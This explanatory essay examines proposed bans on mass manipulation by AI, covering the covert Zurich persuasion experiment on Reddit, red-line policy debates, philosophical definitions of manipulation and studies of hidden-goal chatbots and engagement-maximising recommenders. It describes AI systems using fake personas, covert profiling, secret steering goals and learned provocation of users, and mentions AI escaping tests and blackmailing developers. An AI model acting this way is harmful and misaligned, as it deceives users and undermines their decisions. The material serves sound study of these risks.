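# Prohibiting AI systems built to manipulate people at mass scale: how societal manipulation would be defined and detected

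## What would a ban on mass manipulation by AI forbid?

The proposed bans would forbid AI systems that change what large numbers of people believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. Campaign groups, human rights officials and some legislators want governments to prohibit such systems outright, whereas most other AI rules call for tests or labels. Persuasion, meaning influence through reasons or information that people can examine and reject, would stay legal. The two are hard to tell apart because philosophers and lawyers define manipulation in several competing ways.

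A case from Reddit shows the difficulty. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview without their knowledge. The forum has several million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue them out of them. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some accounts posed as people with a relevant background, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model used the poster's history to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument could be tailored to them. Posters award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the accounts collected more than a hundred. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers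 decided not to publish.

It is unclear which part of this a ban should cover. The comments contained arguments, which readers could weigh and answer. The personas plainly deceived people about who was talking. The profiling was hidden from the people profiled, though good human debaters also size up their opponents. And changing a hundred or so minds on one forum falls far short of societal manipulation, which means manipulation from a common source or system that shifts a population's beliefs or behaviour, or damages the conditions in which it forms them.

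### The systems in question

Conversational AI is a language model that people talk with in text or speech. It bases each reply on the whole conversation and on instructions, normally hidden from users, from the company that runs the service. It can therefore answer the objection a person has just raised, which a leaflet or television advertisement cannot do. If the company rewrites the instructions or retrains the model, it changes every later conversation on the service. The audience is already large. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a July 2026 speech that AI took two years to reach a billion people, while the internet took fifteen. The UN published the text as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

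A recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees, but doesn't write them. On a social platform, a typical system gathers hundreds or thousands of candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, watch it to the end, reply to it or share it. It multiplies those predictions by weights the company has chosen, adds them up for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. The user's reactions then go into the data for the next round of predictions. The software can spread a belief even if nobody at the company favours it. For example, if angry posts draw more replies and the company weights replies heavily, users will see more angry posts.

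A network of AI-run accounts is a large group of social media profiles controlled by one operator, with posts written by a language model. Operators of older networks often pasted the same message into hundreds of accounts, and investigators could find them by the repetition. With a language model, an operator can give each account its own biography, vocabulary and opinions, and can have the accounts reply to one another and to strangers. People tend to treat the number of others who agree as evidence of what is true, or at least normal, and the network makes a view look more widely held than it is. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it, whether software or paid staff write the posts.

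These categories overlap. The Zurich accounts formed a small network, language models wrote their comments, and Reddit's ranking software helped determine who saw them.

### From a 2019 declaration to a 2026 deadline

Early proposals for AI bans focused on practices other than mass manipulation. As Randolph and Rotenberg recount in *The AI Red Line Challenge* (2024), the drafters of the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text, wanted to prohibit secret profiling and social scoring (grading citizens on their conduct). UNESCO's member states opposed social scoring and mass surveillance in their 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

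Manipulation entered the policy debate through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and then had 47 member states. In February 2019, its Committee of Ministers adopted a non-binding declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. The ministers warned that personalised algorithmic persuasion that people don't consciously notice could weaken their ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. They asked member states to open a public debate on where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation, but did not propose a ban.

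The European Commission went further in April 2021, when its draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, included manipulation in a short list of practices to prohibit altogether. The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept the prohibition when they adopted the Act in 2024. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but only to manipulation that meets conditions about the method used and the harm that follows.

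The demand for a worldwide prohibition took its present form on 22 September 2025, when two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. A red line here means a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have now signed, 15 of them winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories name "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children" among the dangers, next to engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. Manipulation seems to have held its place since then. By the organisers' own account, "mass manipulation" was one of six subjects that came up independently in every workshop they held, the others being weapons of mass destruction, loss of control,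 offensive hacking, autonomous weapons and children's safety. (These were the campaign's own workshops, so the agreement may say something about the guest list.)

The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' more detailed plan is less ambitious for that date. Either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states would issue a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. The treaty would come later and include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body.

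By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a list of what such a ban would forbid. Their best opportunity was probably the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities in his opening speech, but under that heading he put dignity, discrimination and the principle that humans must make high-stakes decisions in fields such as justice and healthcare. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the chairs to put a set of prohibitions into the official summary, including one on "manipulative AI design". The co-chairs reported four points of convergence, none of which is a red line. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development,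 the gaps between countries, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need to cooperate.

In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged the countries that host AI development or supply it to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers. Two weeks later, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It supports mandatory testing before release, common standards and perhaps a new international institution. President Trump then told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call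 for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the same position in the Security Council, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. The Center also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two governments are willing to make some agreements on AI.

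The closest thing to an international commitment is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands and signed on 9 November by the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. Neither the declaration nor the September statement mentions manipulation or contains the kind of prohibition the campaign wants. The recent examples of danger that the leaders gave in September all involved AI systems getting round safeguards or breaking into real computers, which suggests that the year's hacking incidents concerned them more than persuasion did.

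Guterres was still raising the subject on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation, undermined trust in institutions and weakened social cohesion, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he asked governments for a framework for managing AI risks within a year, and that timeline runs well past the campaign's deadline of the end of 2026. The next Global Dialogue is set for 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, so the campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass unmet.

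### Technique, purpose, effect or capability

Campaigners for red lines distinguish prohibited uses from prohibited behaviours. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of impersonation. A rule about use forbids a person to direct an AI system to mimic someone, while a rule about behaviour requires the developer to build a system that never passes itself off as human, whatever its user tells it, and to show this before release. The choice determines who has to comply, but not what makes a system legally manipulative. The wordings and complaints in circulation point to four different answers.

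A ban can forbid a technique of influence, whatever the message. The EU, for example, prohibits subliminal manipulation, which works through cues that people do not consciously notice.

A ban can instead depend on what a system was built to do. *Drawing the Line* (2026), which the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital published just before the Geneva meeting, includes a red line of this type against "systems designed to manipulate behaviour or exploit vulnerabilities".

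A ban that targets an effect would depend on what happens to people once the system is running. A government might forbid any system that weakens social cohesion, the trust and tolerance between groups that let a society settle disagreements peacefully. Guterres included this among the harms in his November speech, though he did not propose a ban in those terms.

Finally, a ban can refer to what a system is able to do. One sample red line from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on "large-scale superhuman persuasion", combines capability with use. It would prohibit deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations at once. The organisers offer it as an illustration and do not endorse any specific wording.

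### How researchers measure influence

Most of the good evidence on whether AI systems change beliefs comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who is exposed to the influence. Suppose a study randomly assigns 1,000 of its 2,000 voters to a chatbot that argues for candidate A, while the other 1,000, the control group, talk with the same chatbot about cooking. Because the groups were formed at random, they should be similar in age, politics and everything else, so a difference that appears afterwards comes from the argument or from luck, which matters less as the groups grow. Comparing people who chose to discuss politics with a chatbot against people who didn't would give much weaker evidence, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

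Suppose that afterwards 440 people in the control group and 500 in the other group intend to vote for A. Support is then 44 per cent in the control group and 50 per cent in the other, a difference of 6 percentage points. The other group has about 14 per cent more supporters, not 6 per cent more, because the 60 extra supporters are about 14 per cent of 440.

Researchers often score attitudes on a scale, and then they tend to report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. If the same voters rate their warmth towards A's party from 0 to 100, the control group might average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An average of 54 in the other group would then be an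 effect of 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58 per cent of it. Standard deviations let readers compare studies that used different scales, but they hide what the points on the original scale meant.

An odds ratio is easier to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. In the example, the odds are 500 to 500, or 1, after the political conversation and 440 to 560, or about 0.79, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.27. People often read this as "27 per cent more likely", when support was actually 14 per cent more likely. The ratio also does not show how common the outcome was to begin with. If only 1 per cent of the control group had supported A, the same odds ratio would mean a gain of about a quarter of a percentage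 point.

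## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

An experiment can show that a chatbot won over 6 voters in every 100 without showing whether it persuaded or manipulated them. That depends on how it won them over. Four examples help to compare the competing definitions:

- A health ministry's advert shows a smoker's diseased lungs. The photograph is real, the risks are accurate and the ministry's name is on the poster.
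- A shop's chatbot praises a customer's taste. The customer knows that it praises everybody and that the shop is after a sale.
- A chatbot answers questions about a local referendum. Its operator has secretly instructed it to steer people towards a No vote, but every fact it gives is true.
- A chatbot announces that it will argue for a Yes vote, then produces forty accurate facts in three minutes, all on one side. Nobody could check them at that speed.

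### Influence that goes round reason

Perhaps manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, illustrates the idea with subliminal advertising. If a message that flashed past too quickly to notice could make someone buy a Coke, the buyer's judgement would have played no part. (Such adverts almost certainly do not work that well.)

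Taken literally, though, the definition covers hardly anything else. The encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). None of them completely shuts out the target's reasoning, and neither does anything in the four examples.

A looser version counts every influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation, which covers too much. A job candidate who wears a suit to impress the interviewer would count, because one day's clothes reveal very little about her, but few people would call that manipulation. The frightening advert would also count, at least for smokers who already know the risks, because the picture frightens them without giving them new information. Defenders can widen "reason" to include appropriate emotions, but they then have to say which emotional appeals are appropriate,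 which is close to the question they started with.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection, a definition that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) quote and criticise in *Online Manipulation*. The definition handles the flood of facts well, because forty facts in three minutes leave little time for reflection, even if they are all accurate. Sunstein thinks plain disclosures, such as nutrition labels, are not manipulative, because they give people something to reflect on.

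The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition is a problem because how much reflection an influencer owes someone is a question about values. Susser and colleagues illustrate this with one of Sunstein's own examples, in which he accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if the police are right to trick the kidnapper, they have presumably engaged his judgement as much as they ought to, so by Sunstein's definition they have not manipulated him. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) makes a more practical objection in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that "sufficiency" leaves too much to the opinion of whoever applies the rule.

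### Influence that the target cannot see

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The target either does not notice the influence or misunderstands it, because the manipulator has undermined an assumption that is usually safe. The hiding has to be intentional. Manipulators normally work by exploiting a vulnerability, such as a cognitive bias or a low mood, and they do better if they tailor the approach to one person, but only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. (The same authors are less sparing in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), where the exploitation of vulnerabilities is part of the definition.)

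Susser and colleagues' main example is a woman who loves martinis but agrees that she ought not to drink. In one version, her friends parade martinis in front of her. She may give in, but she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. In the other, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated her, even though she did what she thought best, because they secretly made their own plan part of a decision she thought was hers.

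On this account, the referendum chatbot manipulates its users because it works the same way as the calorie articles, while the health advert does not manipulate anyone. Sunstein asked how much a government must reveal before its influence stops being hidden, and whether it would have to explain the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can easily work out why the warning is there and roughly how it works. It would be different if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking.

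Drawing on the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, Cohen argues that someone trying to influence others can hide either the content of a message or the intention behind it, and that hiding the intention is what makes the influence manipulative. Her example is a tobacco company that pays social media personalities to include its products in their posts. Viewers can see the cigarettes but do not realise that someone is advertising to them. A rule against subliminal images would not cover these posts, because the cigarettes are in plain view.

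The obvious counterexamples to the hidden-influence account are tactics that everybody can see. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people can tell when someone is guilt-tripping them. Susser and colleagues reply that the target either cannot resist such pressure, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and gives in for bad reasons, which is not manipulation. This reply seems to dismiss such cases too quickly. A companion chatbot might send a lonely user pleading messages whenever he tried to log off. He could see exactly what was happening and still find it very hard to leave, but under the hidden-influence account the messages would not count as manipulation.

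Susser and colleagues also point out that manipulation, like deception but unlike lying, has to succeed in affecting somebody. Since such effects are hard to prove, they recommend judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. This is useful for a ban because an inspector could examine the practice without first finding a victim.

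### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, baseless suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

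Fear is an appropriate response to lung cancer, so the health advert passes unless it exaggerates. Open flattery fails if the shop hopes to give the customer an inflated opinion of her taste. Noggle's later book, *Manipulation* (2025), lists flattery among its everyday examples. The referendum chatbot could also fail without lying, by keeping a voter's attention on a minor drawback of the plan or letting her believe that its advice is neutral. The forty facts might leave someone far more certain than the evidence warrants.

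Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. In 1996 Noggle used the ideals of the person exerting the influence, so someone who spreads a panic they sincerely share is not manipulating anyone. Others use an objective standard, which would be easier for a court to apply but would classify some honestly mistaken people as manipulators.

The calorie articles are a problem for this account too. The friends gave the woman true beliefs and improved her decision by her own lights, yet she would probably feel manipulated if she found out. Pressure is another problem, because a parent who buys the phone for a quiet evening need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. In the 2025 book, Noggle answers that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Giving in is then a mistake as well, and all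 manipulation consists of inducing mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. Noggle's answer fits someone who gives in to nagging and regrets it, but the parent may have decided that a quiet evening was worth buying the phone for.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, separates the two by how the influencer chose the method. A persuader picks a method because it will show the other person a reason, while a manipulator does not care whether it does and picks it on other grounds, usually that it works. Klenk originally called this "careless" influence, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many plan meticulously. He now calls his theory the indifference view. One of his examples is a person who shares fake news to show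 which group she belongs to. She may have chosen the story carefully, but she did not choose it to help anyone understand something.

Open flattery and nagging pose no problem for this account, since neither has to be secret or cause a false belief. Under this account, whether the health advert is manipulative depends on why the ministry chose the photograph. Officials were persuading if they chose it because it shows what smoking does, but manipulating if they would have used any picture that scored well in testing, true or not, even though the poster would be the same in both cases.

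The candidate in the suit is also a problem for Klenk's account. She chose the suit because it makes a good impression, and she probably never considered whether it gives the interviewer a reason to hire her. A regulator would also need evidence of how someone chose a message, which is hard to get from a salesman. It may be easier to get from an AI company, because its instructions to a chatbot and the targets it used in training are on record. It is also unclear whether a system can manipulate people when nobody at the company intended it to. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms select content.

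### Deception, coercion and nudges

Deceiving people means causing them to hold a false belief. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, but they think plenty of manipulation involves no deception. For example, one partner in an argument might mention a real event that the other still feels guilty about, purely to wear down their resistance. Lying differs from deception because a false statement is a lie even if nobody believes it. The referendum chatbot never lies, but it may deceive people about its purpose.

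Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealer who wants her sales team to stay late. She could argue that customers shop later in summer, or offer overtime pay, and in both cases the staff can weigh the proposal and refuse. If she credibly threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them, because staying is the only acceptable option left, and they understand that. If she makes the same threat without the power to sack anyone, she manipulates them by deceiving them about their options.

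Nudges are harder to classify. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or much affecting the costs. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate than if she mentions a 10 per cent death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that she has to put it one way or the other. Companies that run recommender systems can make the same argument, since some post has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the inevitability of some influence does not justify every use of it. Passengers on a crowded underground train are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

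Susser and colleagues say that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. Nutrition labels are clearly not manipulative by this definition. Susser and colleagues are less sure about a campaign in Minnesota, where the state told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, to encourage the rest to pay. The statement was true, but readers may not have recognised its purpose.

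### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

People can object to manipulation because of how it affects someone's decision-making or because of what happens as a result. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call these process harm and outcome harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory.

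Outcome harm and process harm can occur separately. If a chatbot uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and he then develops an eating disorder, he has suffered outcome harm even though the process was fair. Staying sober did not harm the woman who read the calorie articles, but her friends interfered with how she made up her mind. Philosophers commonly hold that such interference is wrong in itself, even if a good enough result can outweigh it. It is also suspect in practice because, as *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues, people usually know more about their own lives than the outsiders who try to choose for them.

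El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot's output is rational persuasion if it is likely to change or reinforce a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way that is also likely to damage the user's decision-making. Both definitions depend on likely effects, so an evaluator can apply them before anyone is harmed.

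The taxonomy then sorts the means of influence into six groups and ranks them by how likely they are to cause process harm:

| Risk of process harm | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | False identity, fake expertise |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, social pressure |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism (human-like features) | A human name, simulated feelings |
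| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery, always agreeing with the user |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, framing, cherry-picking |
| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to a user's views or personality |

El-Sayed and colleagues say that the ranking is inexact. Personalisation comes last because it can serve honest arguments as well as dishonest ones. For example, it is reasonable to tell a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster, and one who worries about the climate that it is cleaner. But personalisation also makes the other methods more effective, for instance when a chatbot directs fearmongering at an anxious person.

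They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary. Advice to count calories can help one user and harm another who is already underweight. People also agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. Still, process harm alone would be a very broad basis for a ban. It could cover footballers who mislead defenders and playwrights who work on an audience's emotions, which few people would want the law to restrict.

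Google DeepMind has since built tests based on the taxonomy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants. They used a model's manipulative cues (its propensity) as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, which is a good reason to measure both. In one condition, very close to the referendum chatbot example, the model was given a covert goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

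### Where the definitions disagree

Susser and colleagues themselves discuss graphic cigarette warnings. Most of the other verdicts below come from applying each definition to that example, and defenders of those definitions might dispute some of them.

| Is it manipulation? | Frightening but truthful advert | Open flattery | Hidden goal, only true facts | Flood of one-sided facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
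| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if sheer volume does the convincing |
| Sunstein | Probably not | Probably | Unclear: users reflect on the facts but not on the slant | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No, if the chatbot is open about its side |
| Noggle | No, if the fear fits the risk | Yes, if it aims at an inflated self-image | Yes, if it aims at a distorted picture | Yes, if it aims at unwarranted certainty |
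| Klenk | Depends why the ministry chose the picture | Yes | Yes, if the operator chose facts only for their effect | Yes, if the operator chose volume only for its effect |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Probably not | Possibly: intermediate risk | Probably | Probably |

Advertisers and flatterers existed long before computers, and most adults have learned to discount them. Chatbots make the other two examples much more common and more powerful.

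A chatbot's operator can apply the same secret instruction in millions of private conversations at once, whereas a human adviser with a hidden goal can deceive only so many clients, some of whom will discuss the advice with each other. Fact-checkers will find nothing wrong if every statement is true, and no opponent is present to mention what the chatbot left out. Users have also come for advice, so they have less reason to be on guard than when reading a campaign leaflet.

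Some evidence suggests that secrecy makes manipulation more effective, as well as ethically worse. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw a display that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the objective. The display exposed emotional tactics as well as the goal, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of revealing the goal.

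Scanning conversations for manipulative language may not be enough to detect manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people sought everyday advice, in some cases from chatbots with hidden incentives. Scores from existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not track how much people's beliefs changed. These methods would have even less to detect in a chatbot that stated only facts.

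A flood of facts is harder to classify because it looks so much like good argument. Few human campaigners could answer every objection with a dozen relevant and accurate facts, but a language model can do it all day, and experiments suggest that dense information is a large part of what makes AI persuasive. A voter given forty facts could examine any one of them, as persuasion requires, but not all of them before the conversation moves on, so she may end up trusting the argument because it contains so many.

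In a note to their definitions, El-Sayed and colleagues describe arguments in a language or technical vocabulary that the listener cannot follow as "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". The same reasoning would seem to cover facts that arrive too fast to check. But speed matters less if the voter has a transcript and three weeks until polling day, and a good lecture also contains more facts than its audience can check. Banning the rapid delivery of many facts could therefore prohibit a great deal of teaching and campaigning, although a ban without that rule might miss chatbots' most effective method of persuasion.

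### Is there a line at all?

Some philosophers think that any attempt to define manipulation will fail. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that people associate manipulation with many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen developed the idea in a 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In his view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. For example, it might exploit psychological weaknesses, lack transparency, or depart from what people expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so there is no point at which persuasion stops and manipulation begins.

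Everyday influence mixes rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence about exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. They think the distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters in theory but is "hard to sustain in practice". Philosophers are not close to settling the matter either. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned two special issues on manipulation, the first a debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen scheduled for September 2026.

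Sunstein replies that an approximate definition is enough for the law if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. He doubts that anyone can capture the everyday concept exactly, but he still proposes a legal right against manipulation. Courts handle other matters of degree, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, without a formula for "reasonable". The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act already distinguishes "lawful persuasion" from the manipulation that the Act prohibits.

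This addresses the general worry about vagueness better than the specific worry about facts. A rough definition could cover the referendum chatbot, which is manipulative on most of the accounts, and leave the health advert alone, but it would not help a judge decide whether forty true statements in three minutes amount to manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people should stop arguing about the word "manipulation", identify the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. A legislature that followed her suggestion might forbid companies to give advice chatbots goals that users do not know about, and deal with speed and one-sidedness separately.

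## Can an AI system manipulate people when nobody intends it to?

A rule against hidden goals would cover an operator who secretly tells a chatbot to steer voters towards a No vote, but not a system that started steering people because that raised its score in training. Engineers usually choose a number for a recommender system or chatbot to maximise, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings, rather than write down what it should do in each situation. Training then adjusts the software towards whatever raised that number before. If changing the user raises the number, the software can learn to do that, even if nobody at the company wants it to or knows about it.

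An invented example shows how a system that maximizes clicks can manipulate users without anyone intending it. Users click a neutral post with probability 0.5. They click a provocative post with probability 0.4, but it leaves them agitated, and they then click the next neutral post with probability 0.8. A system that plans one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the neutral post. A system that plans two steps ahead calculates 1.0 expected clicks from two neutral posts (0.5 + 0.5) and 1.2 from a provocative post followed by a neutral one (0.4 + 0.8), so it shows the provocative post first.

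The software can learn this without any concept of anger. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for planning ahead, it tries different choices and repeats those that led to higher total rewards. Designers also set a discount factor, γ (gamma), which determines how much a later click counts compared with one now. Provocation earns the higher total reward if 0.4 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which happens when γ is above one third.

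Real platforms do optimize for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a recommender on signals of users' later behaviour. The method raised engagement and retention in tests on live users.

Planning only one step ahead would not be safe either. Suppose users click a misleading headline with probability 0.7, feel cheated, and click the next post with probability 0.2. The one-step system now picks the misleading headline. The two-step system avoids it, because it yields 0.9 expected clicks in total and the alternative yields 1.0. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to argue that no planning horizon removes every incentive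 to influence users.

Long-term incentives can also come from how a company updates its system. It might train the system only to get the next click, but repeatedly retrain and adjust it and keep whichever version earns the most. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that this process could favour long-term manipulation.

### What an investigator would have to show

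Carroll and colleagues organise the possible definitions of manipulation by AI around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An investigator would need to look for different evidence of each.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so raises its reward in training. In the click example, anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate whether it does. On a real platform, an investigator would need the training objective, the training data and a causal account of how posts affect users. The objective alone can mislead, since a language model may learn to manipulate by imitating novels and online arguments, without being rewarded for manipulation. A system may also have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because its training was too short.

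To establish intent, the investigator would have to show that the behaviour is part of a systematic pattern that serves the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects that objective. They still hold the system's designers responsible and do not attribute a mind to the software.

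Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system acts to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people, but the question may prompt them to say they are aware. Users can be wrong about how the software works, and its designers may not fully understand it either. Sunstein's question about how much has to be revealed also applies, because most people on social media probably realise that software ranks the posts they see, but few could say what it maximises.

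To establish harm, the investigator would have to compare what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise, then judge whether the difference was bad. People may disagree about that judgment, for example when a feed leads a man to become a vegetarian.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation. They think covertness is probably necessary, and that reducing incentives to manipulate would help whether or not incentives belong in the definition.

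### Intention without a mind

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to software. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome when it would have no reason to act if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

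The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows showing what affects what. It includes the agent's decision and its utility, the number it tries to maximise. Call the agent's actual rule for choosing actions π, an alternative rule π′, and the outcomes in question Y. Leaving out some detail about chance events, the agent intends Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

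where EU means expected utility, and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. The second condition keeps side effects out.

In the click example, π is to provoke, which is worth 1.2 clicks, and π′ is to stay neutral, which is normally worth 1.0. If the user would click the second post with probability 0.8 whatever came first, staying neutral would be worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks. This exceeds the 1.2 from provoking, so the system intends to raise the later click rate.

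If provocative posts also make users dislike their political opponents, but this dislike has no effect on clicks, then fixing the dislike in advance leaves the neutral option at 1.0. By this definition, the system does not intend the dislike. This would leave a serious gap in a ban, because a feed could set millions of people against one another every day and the damage to social cohesion would count as an unintended side effect, as in the example of Alice's car. Some legal definitions of intent include the almost certain side effects of what a person wants, but Ward and colleagues chose a narrower one.

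Their definition also doesn't separate good methods from bad ones. In their recommender example, a user watches anything that suits his taste for comedy or drama, and anything addictive. Under the definition, the system intends to make him watch whether it matches his taste or shows him addictive videos.

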